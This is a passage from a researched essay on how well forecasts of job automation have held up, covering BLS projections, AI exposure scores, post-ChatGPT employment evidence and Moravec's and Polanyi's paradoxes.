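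In all three evaluations, BLS beat the baseline on office work, production, sales, computing, and doctors, nurses and other health professionals, but did worse than the baseline on management, transport and healthcare support, the group that includes care aides. For 2014–24, its biggest improvements over the baseline were in office work, where its error was 1.44 percentage points compared with 2.07, and in production, where it was 0.29 compared with 0.84. Office and factory jobs had been losing share since at least 2000, so BLS did best where past trends already pointed in the right direction.

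### How fast the mix of jobs changes

An error of 21 points is hard to judge without knowing how much the job mix normally changes. *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) measures this back to 1880. For each decade, it adds up the absolute changes in every occupational group's share of US employment and calls the total "churn". For example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 per cent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points to churn for that decade. Churn is the same quantity as the error of BLS's naive baseline, apart from differences in data and in how finely occupations are divided.

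Deming and colleagues found that the mix of occupations changed less from 1990 to 2017 than in any other period in their record. It changed most from 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points and transport's fell from 15 to 8 per cent as cars displaced railways. The 1990 to 2017 period includes most of the decade in which Frey and Osborne's paper became famous.

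Even the largest declines in broad groups of occupations have been gradual. Farming employed more than 40 per cent of American workers in 1880 and about 3 per cent in 1970. This was one of the largest changes technology has made to work, yet farming lost only 20 to 25 per cent of its share each decade. Blue-collar production jobs have lost about 20 per cent of their share per decade since 1970. Office and administrative jobs lost 12 per cent of their share in one recent decade and 22 per cent in the next. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5 to 5.7 per cent of employment between 2013 and 2023, a loss of about a quarter. Individual occupations can shrink much faster, as typists did, but a broad group that lost half its share in ten years would be declining faster than farming did as it mechanised.

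The popular reading of Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent estimate also looks extreme by this measure. If all their high-risk jobs had disappeared over two decades and other occupations had grown to replace them, occupational shares would have changed by a total of 94 percentage points, or 47 per decade. The actual change in 2014–24, a decade that included a pandemic, was 21 points.

Churn from 2010 to 2019 was among the lowest since the 1880s, but churn from 2010 to 2022 was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Deming and colleagues think technology may be part of the reason, pointing to online shopping and to growth in software and engineering jobs, but they could not tell whether the increase would last beyond the pandemic. Some occupational change is hard to predict from a list of tasks. For example, the country had about four million more managers in 2023 than in 2013, partly, they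 suspect, because employers gave existing workers grander titles. Among occupational groups, BLS made its largest error for 2014–24 on management.

### A harder baseline

A forecast that assumes no change is easy to beat. Extending each occupation's recent growth trend would also have predicted the decline of office work. The test of BLS's method is therefore whether its industry models and expert adjustments make its forecasts more accurate than this simpler method.

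Maxim Massenkoff, who later co-wrote Anthropic's study of exposure and observed use, ran this test on the *Occupational Outlook Handbook* by comparing its outlooks from the 1940s to the 1990s with how the jobs later fared. The handbook grew out of a 1946 report meant to help returning veterans choose careers. Its early editions contained no formal numbers. According to Rosenthal's *The quality of BLS projections* (1999), the outlooks were based on informed judgement until 1960 and on statistical projections from then on. Massenkoff described his results in *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of the NPR podcast The Indicator from Planet Money.

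The outlooks ranked jobs well. The third of jobs with the most optimistic outlooks grew by 57 per cent over the next two decades (about 2.3 per cent a year), and the bottom third grew by 12 per cent (about 0.6 per cent a year). Since even the bottom third grew on average, a poor outlook usually did not mean that a job would disappear.

Much of that accuracy came from trends already under way. Massenkoff said the handbook "wins out a little bit" when compared with the trend, but he and McCrory wrote in Anthropic's report that the government's forecasts, though right about direction, had "added little predictive value" beyond a straight-line extension of the past.

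The handbook's reasoning was often good. In the 1950s and 1960s it expected more work for archaeologists because motorway building would dig up artefacts, and more for vets because families moving to the suburbs would get dogs. In the 1970s it expected long hair to be bad for barbers. But most such forces build up over years, so by the time an analyst can name one, the employment trend usually already reflects part of its effect. The handbook could also badly underestimate a trend. In the 1940s it said the decline of telegraph operators would probably not be sharp enough to cause heavy, prolonged layoffs.

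Atalay's results suggest a similar amount of skill. He took BLS's projections for 2010–20, which BLS never evaluated because of the pandemic, and compared them with the growth in employment share of 100 fairly broad occupational groups up to 2019. The projections explained 25.6 per cent of the variation, and those for 2000–10 explained 16.3 per cent. Some misses were large. For example, BLS projected that telemarketing jobs would grow by 7 per cent over the decade from 2010, but the number fell by almost half.

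Atalay's regression also shows that the differences in growth BLS projected between groups were about the right size on average. When BLS projected that one group would outgrow another by 10 percentage points, the actual gap averaged about 11. The projected growth rates varied only about half as much as the actual ones, so for a single occupation BLS often had the right direction but far too small a number. This caution is appropriate for a forecaster with modest skill. If a forecaster can explain only a quarter of the variation, forecasts as spread out as real outcomes will have larger errors, on average, than forecasts hedged towards the middle. Most automation forecasts instead predict more extreme changes than their accuracy justifies.

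Frey and Osborne's scores alone explained 18.5 per cent of the variation in Atalay's data, against 2 per cent in Coelli and Borland's. Adding the scores to BLS's projections raised the share explained in Atalay's data from 25.6 to 33.9 per cent. The two studies' results probably differ because Atalay covered a longer period, measured shares of employment, and used 100 broad groups where Coelli and Borland used 701 occupations. Averaging over broad groups removes a lot of noise, and Atalay notes that prediction gets worse with finer categories. The scores were also closely correlated (0.79) with how routine each group's work was. Atalay did not test whether a simple measure of routineness would have improved BLS's projections just as much, but Coelli and Borland's findings suggest it might well have.

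### The jobs that were supposed to move abroad

In the 2000s, people feared that office work would move over the internet to countries with lower wages. The reasoning resembled Frey and Osborne's, with foreign workers in place of machines. The economist Alan Blinder used O*NET's descriptions of occupations to judge which jobs someone could do from far away. Jobs that need face-to-face contact, such as child care, or physical presence, such as short-order cooking, scored low. He estimated that roughly a quarter of US jobs could move offshore.

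Adam Ozimek, another economist, checked Blinder's list of offshorable jobs in 2019. According to Massenkoff and McCrory's summary, most of the jobs had kept up healthy employment growth a decade on. They could still have grown more slowly than other jobs, and Atalay's comparison allows for this. Using an average of Blinder's index and a similar one by two other economists, he found that offshorable jobs did tend to lag. But the averaged index explained only 6.5 per cent of the variation in employment growth between 2010 and 2019, about a quarter of what BLS's projections explained over the same years.

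Blinder may have been right about which jobs could move offshore, but his index, like an exposure score, did not cover adoption or growth in demand.

### Clerical work and the turning point

The argument against trusting trends comes from clerical work. In *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, Hunt and Hunt (1986) tried to narrow the range of opinion on how computers would affect it. Clerical workers, a category that included bank tellers, postal clerks and teachers' aides as well as secretaries and typists, grew from just under one in ten US employees in 1940 to one in five by 1980. Some observers in the 1960s had predicted that the first wave of office computers would seriously harm clerical employment, but this did not happen. Carey and Kasunic (1982) checked BLS's projections for 1980 and found that cashiers and bank tellers had gained many more jobs than projected, despite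 talk of a coming "cashless society".

The predictions returned after the microprocessor arrived. Hunt and Hunt reviewed BLS's projections and three from outside the agency. Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin covered the whole economy, Matthew Drennan covered six office industries, and David Roessner covered banking and insurance. For each group of occupations, Roessner estimated how much of the working time needed in 1980 would still be needed in later years, a method that resembled today's exposure scores.

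The data available at the time could not settle the matter. Clerical employment fell between 1981 and 1982, for the first time in about 25 years, during the deepest recession since the 1930s. People who feared automation saw the fall as proof, but the recession could also explain it. The clerical share of employment had already been rising more slowly in the 1970s, and nobody could be sure whether the slowdown was temporary or the share was reaching its peak.

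Clerical employment was close to a peak when *Occupational employment projections* (Silvestri and Lukasiewicz, 1985) presented BLS's outlook for 1984–95. BLS deliberately departed from the historical trend and projected that clerical growth would slow considerably. It was right to expect a change, but the eventual change went well beyond a slowdown. Deming and colleagues found that secretaries, typists and other front-office staff fell from 5.8 per cent of US jobs in 1990 to 2.2 per cent in 2024, while billing, financial and other back-office clerks fell from 2 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

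A forecaster in 1980 who extended the trend of the previous forty years would have predicted that clerical work would grow well past a fifth of all jobs, and would have been badly wrong. The people who predicted that computers would reverse the trend were right. But others had made the same prediction in the 1960s, and extending the trend gave much better forecasts for another decade or more. After the reversal, the front-office share shrank by about a quarter per decade, roughly as fast as farming had declined.

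The best argument for automation forecasts is that extrapolating a trend cannot predict when the trend will end. BLS's small average advantage over simple methods is weak evidence of which forecasts are better at predicting the rare decade when a large occupation's trend reverses. But a forecaster who predicts a reversal every decade will eventually be right, and early forecasts for clerical work were off by about twenty years.

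## Newer AI exposure scores and the employment record through 2026

Economists are now looking for another such reversal, this time in the office and professional work that language models can do. They can compare employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but they also need to know which occupations to watch. Frey and Osborne's scores were poorly suited to this because they came from a workshop that judged the equipment of 2013 and expected creative work to resist automation. Other researchers have since built scores around particular technologies. Many studies of AI and employment sort occupations by one of these scores, so errors in the score can distort their findings.

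### Four ways to score an occupation

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans based their AI exposure scores on the abilities each occupation requires, such as written comprehension and finger dexterity. They paid online gig workers to judge how closely each ability listed in O*NET relates to each of a set of AI applications, such as image recognition or language modelling. These judgements give each ability an exposure value, and an occupation's score is the average of those values, weighted by how much the job relies on each ability. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), a comparison of several measures, the team then rescaled the scores of 774 occupations to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 1 is well above average but does not correspond to any share of an occupation's tasks.

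Michael Webb used software to compare the text of AI patents with the task descriptions of each occupation, reasoning that a job is more exposed if inventors have patented ways of doing what its workers do. He did the same for software patents and robot patents, so each occupation has three scores.

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, introduced the scale that scores a task 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Time saved counted only if the quality of the result did not fall, and both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks. If extra software counts, the human ratings imply that up to 49 per cent of US workers could have at least half of their tasks exposed. This figure is close to Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent but measures something different, and the team stated that exposure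 does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them.

The ratings also describe old models, including the GPT-3.5 family but not GPT-4. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the ratings, lists further limits: the ratings cover a US list of separate tasks, and they measure time saved where someone can verify the output. Eloundou and colleagues state these limits, but people who reuse the scores often leave them out.

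The newest scores come from records of what people do with chatbots. Anthropic's software compares each anonymised Claude conversation with O*NET's task descriptions and assigns it to the closest match. Microsoft built a similar score from about 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic combined conversation records with the Eloundou ratings into a measure they call observed exposure. A task gets 0 if its Eloundou score is below 0.5, or if it accounts for fewer than about 100 of the work-related queries they sampled. Otherwise its coverage is

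$$0.5 + 0.5a,$$

where *a* is the share of the task's use that hands the work over to Claude instead of helping a person do it. They then average the tasks, weighting each by the time workers spend on it.

Here are both measures for an invented accounts clerk:

| Task | Share of working time | Eloundou score | Automated share of use | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter invoices in a ledger | 40% | 1 | 60% | 0.8 |
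| Answer suppliers' emails | 20% | 1 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Match payments to invoices in the accounting system | 30% | 0.5 | Too little use to count | 0 |
| Hand out petty cash | 10% | 0 | None | 0 |

The clerk's Eloundou score is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.75, and the observed exposure is 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44. Neither number is a share of jobs or hours. A task counts as exposed under the Eloundou rubric if AI would at least halve the time it takes, so using AI for the first three tasks would free at least 45 per cent of the clerk's hours. The observed exposure doesn't mean that Claude does 44 per cent of clerks' work, because a task gets at least half credit once it passes about 100 queries, even if most clerks have never used Claude for it.

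Computer and mathematical occupations score 94 per cent on feasible AI use but only 33 per cent on observed use. Office and administrative work scores 90 per cent on the feasible measure. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any single occupation, at 75 per cent, and data-entry keyers are at 67 per cent. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have no observed exposure.

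The Eloundou ratings broadly matched later use. Of the tasks for which Massenkoff and McCrory saw people using Claude, 97 per cent had a score of 0.5 or 1, compared with about 56 per cent of all tasks. The ratings are therefore good at identifying tasks that people will not use a chatbot for, but much less informative about which of the remaining tasks people will use one for.

### How far the scores can be trusted

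*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) used three recent models to rate tasks again with the Eloundou rubric, and their ratings differed widely. Average exposure ranged from 14 to 51 per cent of a job's tasks, and agreement on individual tasks was as low as 57 per cent. According to Northwestern University's account of the research, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model's ratings put 3 per cent of occupations at high risk and another's put 51 per cent there. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

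These differences carry over into employment estimates. When Yin and colleagues ran the same analysis with each model's ratings, the estimated effect on individual workers varied 2.4-fold. At the county level, one set of ratings implied that exposure had significantly reduced employment, while another gave a small positive effect that could be due to chance.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the tasks in the middle of the scale. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) estimates how often each model mislabels tasks that need extra software. Claude 4.5 mostly labelled them as tasks a language model could do alone, while Gemini 2.5 labelled 35 per cent of them as not feasible. The line between a model alone and a model with tools was fairly clear in early 2023, but it is harder to draw now that ordinary chatbots can search the web,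 run code and read files. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what the question means rather than what AI can do.

A different rubric can give more consistent results. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how well tasks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and scored feedback. Three newer models ranked occupations almost identically, with correlations of about 0.97. The ratings could still be wrong, because similar models may share the same mistakes, as the technologists in Frey and Osborne's workshop may have.

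Usage data don't rely on a model's assessment of itself, but chatbot users are not a cross-section of workers. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 per cent of US employment, 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of business use through its programming interface. Food preparation workers account for 8.8 per cent of employment and 0.7 per cent of conversations. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tested whether this matters by running the same employment analysis, on 13.1 million survey records from 2015 to 2024, with ten different usage-based scores. The size of the estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9.

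They also compared two versions of the Massenkoff and McCrory score, one built from consumer conversations and one from business use of the same Claude models. With the consumer version, higher exposure was associated with lower employment. The business version gave a positive estimate that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. All the effects were small. With the published score, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with an employment rate 0.14 percentage points lower.

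Yin and Ogut then adjusted the scores to weight each occupation by its share of the workforce instead of its share of conversations. This shrank the estimate by 42 per cent for Copilot and by 93 per cent for the Massenkoff and McCrory score. The adjustment is debatable because heavy business use of AI in an occupation may be exactly what a forecaster of displacement wants to measure. For a score based solely on conversation shares, the adjustment would leave only the number of people in each occupation.

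It also weakens one piece of evidence for observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory reported that for every 10 points of extra coverage, BLS projected 0.6 points less employment growth over 2024–34, and that the Eloundou ratings alone showed no such link. Yin and Ogut's adjustment removes about 45 per cent of the link. BLS projections are also a weak test, since they have only slightly outperformed the naive baseline.

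Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, raises a more basic doubt about whether the scores by Felten's and Eloundou's teams measure exposure to AI. Across 773 occupations, the two scores correlate at 0.86 with each other. Felten's score also correlates at 0.85 with a simple index of how much cognitive ability a job needs and at −0.91 with an index of manual ability. The corresponding figures for Eloundou's score are 0.70 and −0.83. Both scores are associated with higher pay, but the association reverses when Rai controls for cognitive content. Webb's patent score is almost unrelated to either of them (0.03 and −0.03) and only weakly related to cognitive work, but nobody has shown that it measures exposure to AI any better.

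Language models do cognitive work, so a good measure of exposure to them should give office jobs high scores. Comparing employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations is therefore close to comparing office jobs with manual jobs, and anything else that affected office jobs after 2022 will look like an effect of AI.

### Unemployment before language models

Before ChatGPT, exposure scores had some success at ranking occupations by growth, as in the OECD's comparison for 2012 to 2019. But headcounts can hide job losses if employers dismiss some workers while hiring others with different skills, so Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, used monthly unemployment insurance claims from every US state between 2010 and 2020. For each occupational group, they divided the number of people receiving benefits by the number either employed or receiving benefits.

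No single score predicted this rate well. The best, from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, explained 10.7 per cent of the variation between occupations, states and months, and Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1 per cent. The scores were also only weakly related, with one typically explaining about a tenth of the variation in another. But when Frank, Ahn and Moro combined a dozen scores in one model, the scores explained 29.8 per cent of the variation in the rate. Adding the scores to a model that already included education, skills, state, year and season raised the share explained from 57.4 to 75.5 per cent. Frank, Ahn and Moro took this as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment.

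A less interesting explanation is that the scores may simply be distinguishing broad groups of workers. The claims data contain only about two dozen such groups, such as construction or office work, and a dozen different scores may be enough to tell nearly all of them apart. Construction workers claim benefits more often than office workers for reasons that have little to do with AI. The scores' mixed relationships with unemployment are consistent with this explanation. In the full model, higher scores for robots went with more unemployment, but higher Frey and Osborne probabilities and higher language-model scores went with less. Several of the scores also date from late in the period or after it, so the model describes past unemployment and did not forecast it.

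### Young workers since ChatGPT

The most current data for the years since 2022 are payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford obtained from ADP, a payroll company. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million employees at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026, and the researchers sort occupations into five groups by Eloundou score. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as it did in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15 per cent in data up to July 2025. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10 per cent.

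Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations. The decline in employment also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where Claude tends to do the work from those where it tends to assist. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment was about 10 per cent lower where automated use was one standard deviation higher, and this effect shrank steadily with age. Assistive use had no such effect on the young and was associated with slightly higher employment for workers over 40. Interest rates and the pandemic do not obviously explain this pattern.

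The Stanford researchers call their findings descriptive and give three reasons for caution. One is that exposed occupations were already on a different path. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in them rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level during the pandemic, then fell by about 30 points. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

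The second is education. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, so anything that hurts recent graduates will hurt those occupations most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 points to 9 and was only weakly significant. In a sample starting in 2021, it fell from 19 points to 6 and could have been due to chance. The adjustment may remove some of AI's effect, since language models are best at the kind of written-down knowledge that formal education teaches and may harm graduates for that reason. The researchers therefore treat the figures with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range.

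Third, national surveys show a much weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data and 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where the true gap could be zero. The two gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points). But in education, health and public administration, exposed occupations did worse by 7 points in the payroll data and better by 25 points in the survey. ADP's sample leans towards larger firms, so some young people missing from its exposed jobs may be working for employers outside the sample. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey may also account for part of the difference.

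Massenkoff and McCrory looked for the same effects in the government's monthly household survey. They found that the gap in unemployment rates between the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and workers with none had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. Their method could detect an increase of about one percentage point but could easily miss a few tenths of a point. It would therefore have detected a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3 to 6 per cent.

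They did find a sign of weaker hiring among young workers. About 2 per cent of 22- to 25-year-olds started a job in a less exposed occupation each month, and that rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, a drop that was barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 had no such drop. This matches the Stanford result in direction and age group, but is less certain. Unemployment can stay stable while hiring weakens, because a graduate whom nobody hires has no previous occupation for the survey to record, and may go back to college or take a different job.

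### Clerks, managers and the wrong ranking

Dividing workers by age can obscure differences between occupations. The labour economist Gad Levanon compared the exposure scores with occupations' employment growth in BLS data for 2023–25, after removing the part that came from growth in their industries. Across 29 white-collar groups, growth had a correlation of +0.28 with Felten's index and +0.05 with the Eloundou score. Both should be clearly negative if exposure meant near-term displacement. With only 29 groups, the +0.28 could be chance, so it does not show that exposed occupations grew faster, but the results count against the idea that these scores rank white-collar jobs by risk.

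The large declines were in clerical work. Employment of customer service representatives, an occupation of 2.9 million people, grew by 3.2 per cent a year in 2015–19 and shrank by 4.2 per cent a year in 2023–25. Over the same periods, annual employment growth rose from 4.7 to 5.5 per cent among operations managers and from 1.6 to 2.9 per cent among engineers. Levanon thinks the difference depends on how completely someone can specify and check a job's output. Removing the tasks that AI can do leaves little of a records clerk's job, but a manager still has to persuade people and answer for the result. Task lists don't include accountability, so scores based on them don't measure it.

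This may also explain why the Stanford study found no gap among experienced workers. Its most exposed groups contain both clerks and professionals, so growth in one could have offset decline in the other. But Levanon formed his explanation after seeing the data, which covers only about 46 per cent of employment, and he acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects of generative AI from those of older software or a general slowdown in white-collar hiring. Others can check his prediction that claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators, which were still growing or flat, will start declining within two to three years.

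### Interest rates, education or AI

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this and other changes that year may explain much of the deterioration in exposed jobs. The paper uses unemployment claims up to October 2025. Workers in exposed occupations are normally less likely to claim benefits than others, but this gap began to shrink in early 2022 and did not keep shrinking after ChatGPT's release. When the analysis allowed the effect of exposure to vary with the interest rate, the period after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. When it left interest rates out, ChatGPT appeared to have a large effect.

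Frank and colleagues found similar timing among graduates. In more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, the classes of 2021 and 2022 entered the most exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap appeared months before ChatGPT's release. They also cite researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall before the release, and that advertisements for senior and junior jobs fell at similar rates.

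Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested interest rates, and controlling for them changed the estimate for young workers only from 17.9 points to 17.8. They used a measure of how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to interest rates before 2020. This measure is highest in occupations such as construction, and they acknowledge that it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office employers. Frank and colleagues instead tested whether the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations moved with the interest rate over time. With that test, any cause that built up on roughly the same schedule, including the spread of AI, could look like an effect of interest rates.

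Unemployment claims also cover a different group from the Stanford finding. They count people who lost a job and qualify for benefits, which excludes most new graduates, whereas the Stanford finding is about young people whom firms did not hire. Interest rates and a correction after pandemic over-hiring may have driven the rise in claims, while AI may have contributed to the fall in junior hiring.

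The gap for young workers is harder to explain by interest rates after 2022, because rates levelled off and then fell while the gap kept growing until at least June 2026. Frank and colleagues reply that a slowly widening gap fits a problem that began before ChatGPT. It also fits a technology that spreads gradually, and they themselves point out that models improved steadily before and after ChatGPT's launch, so no single date marks the start of AI's effects.

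Education is harder to separate from AI exposure because the two overlap so much. In the Stanford data, graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of the workforce in any of the least exposed occupations, so nobody can compare exposed and unexposed versions of the same highly educated work. The best available evidence comes from occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees. There, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed ones, and the split extended to workers up to age 30. A bad job market for graduates would not produce that pattern. However, Frank and colleagues found that graduates whose courses covered more of the tasks language models can do got their first jobs slightly faster after ChatGPT's release, which we would not expect if AI had made those skills worthless, though students choose their courses, so these graduates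 may have differed in other ways.

### Employers that use AI and employers that do not

The comparisons so far are between occupations, but a more direct approach is to compare workers and firms that use AI with similar ones that do not. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Up to December 2024, earnings and hours changed by the same amount on average for chatbot users and non-users, and the data rule out differences of more than 2 per cent. The result also held for daily users.

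The Danish workers did change how they worked. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93 per cent had used one at work and 19 per cent said it saved them more than an hour a day. Of the users, 85 per cent reported spending the time they saved on other tasks, which is one way a large effect on tasks can have little effect on employment.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found the decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not lose young workers any faster than other workplaces. This is the most direct evidence that something other than AI caused the decline, but the records stop at the end of 2024, before much of the widening in the US data. About 40 per cent of workers in workplaces that did not encourage chatbots had used them anyway, so the comparison group also included AI users. A firm that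 has not adopted AI may also cut junior hiring because it expects to need fewer juniors, or because it has lost business to a competitor that has adopted AI.

By contrast, a US study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that from 2023 junior employment fell at firms that had advertised for staff to work on generative AI, relative to firms that had not. Frank and colleagues accept that this design is the closest to the one they want, but note that junior employment had begun to flatten relative to senior employment in mid-2022. Firms that advertise such roles may also differ from others in ways that affect whom they hire.

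To separate AI's effect on junior hiring from other causes, researchers would need monthly records of which firms use AI to do work and the age and occupation of each person they hire. They could then check whether junior hiring falls more after a firm adopts AI than it does at similar firms that face the same interest rates and hire from the same pool of graduates. ADP anonymises its firms, so the Stanford researchers cannot match them to data on AI use. The Danish records can be matched this way, but the published results end in December 2024.

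## Moravec's paradox and mistakes about which tasks machines would master

Any forecast that machines will take over a job depends on a claim about what machines can do, and forecasters have often got that claim wrong. In 2004 two economists used driving as their example of work that computers could not do. In 2013 Frey and Osborne counted driving among the jobs machines could do and expected creative and social work to be hard to automate. Ten years later, language models were drafting advertisements and answering customers' complaints, but no machine could fix a burst pipe. Researchers have suggested several general rules for predicting which tasks machines will master first, and the best known comes from robotics.

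### Moravec's observation

By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play a good game of checkers. In the early 1970s research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers so that programs could collect information from the real world. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *The Universal Robot* that the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the robots did much worse than a six-month-old baby. They took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed completely.

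In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec generalized this into what people now call Moravec's paradox. He wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility.

Moravec's explanation was that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement contain a billion years of evolved experience of how to survive in the world. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and he called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". On this account, people find seeing easier than reasoning because they evolved to be far better at it.

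In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) argued that if computers soon automated most information handling, people would still have to do construction, repair, cleaning and transport. He used mental arithmetic to show how poorly the brain's wiring suits some tasks, since tens of billions of neurons strain to process about one digit a second. If the same brain were rewired as 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would do a trillion calculations a second, a million times as many as early computers.

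Moravec compared two kinds of ability, but the popular version of the paradox says more broadly that whatever people find hard is easy for computers, and the reverse. Some of AI's founders doubted even the narrower claim. In a 1983 passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Moravec's paradox*, Allen Newell called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and recognition very difficult.

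### Rules that nobody can state

Economists reached similar predictions through different reasoning. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell", giving the example of driving, a skill that no amount of theory about cars can replace. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, by the labour economist David Autor (2014), named the problem after him and argued that much of the history of computerisation could have been predicted from it.

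A programmer writing a conventional program has to spell out every step, so if the people who do a task cannot explain how they do it, the programmer has nothing to write down. The routine-task theory, which sorted occupations more successfully than Frey and Osborne's scores did, rests on this point, because a routine task is one whose rules somebody can state. The theory could also explain why jobs at the top and bottom of the pay scale grew together, since managers and cleaners both rely on judgements that they could not write out as instructions. Autor treats this polarisation as an example of Polanyi's paradox.

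Moravec's and Polanyi's ideas both imply that vision, walking and driving are hard to automate, since these abilities are ancient or depend on ancient skills and nobody can fully explain them. The two ideas have different implications for language. Karen Levy (2021), in a draft on robotic trucking, notes that Autor and his co-authors put selling a product and writing a legal brief among the non-routine tasks that computers were unlikely to take over. Polanyi's paradox supports that classification. Moravec's reasoning implies that both tasks should be among the easier ones, since people have been writing briefs for a very short time.

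The weak step in the economists' argument was inferring that no machine could do a task because nobody could state its rules. A learning system can work from examples instead. Autor recognized this in 2014, describing how computer scientists were building machines that infer from examples the rules people follow without knowing it. He still called the obstacles to replacing workers in tasks that need adaptability, common sense and creativity "immense".

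### Driving

Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who had worked with Autor, gave the most famous statement of the economists' view in their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*. They argued that the future belonged to people who were good at complex communication and at solving problems without rule-based solutions. They arranged tasks on a spectrum, with arithmetic at one end and driving near the other. Much mortgage lending was at the same end as arithmetic, because a bank can more or less reduce the decision to a rule about credit scores.

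Levy and Murnane's example was a left turn across oncoming traffic, reproduced in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, a newspaper columnist's blog post. The driver faces cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, trees and a traffic policeman, and has to estimate the size and position of each and how dangerous it is. Levy and Murnane wrote that putting this knowledge into software was "at present enormously difficult" except in highly structured situations, and concluded that computers could not easily replace drivers. The phrase "at present" made this a reasonable description of 2004, but MIT News left it out of its headline, *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write*.

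Google's engineers made that description outdated within a decade. Their first target was to drive 100,000 miles on public roads, which took less than a year. The second was to complete ten 100-mile routes around the San Francisco Bay Area, including Lombard Street's hairpin bends, each without the person at the wheel steering or touching the brake. That took another year and a half. By about 2013 the cars had driven more than half a million miles without causing an accident, though always with a person ready to take over.

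Nobody had worked out how to write down what a human driver knows, so the engineers of self-driving cars used other means, including lasers that work in the dark. One engineer was riding along an unlit country road when the car slowed for no apparent reason. He assumed the software had a bug until he noticed a deer walking on the verge.

Frey and Osborne were therefore right to call driving automatable in 2013, at least as a claim about where the technology was heading. But the cars were far from ready to sell. They had trouble in rain, and Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, estimated that without a person they could go only about 50,000 miles on freeways before making a major mistake. He thought nobody would accept that risk.

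Thirteen years later, driverless taxis are an ordinary service in some American cities. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was open to the public in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Its fleet had about 4,000 cars in October, and the company reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

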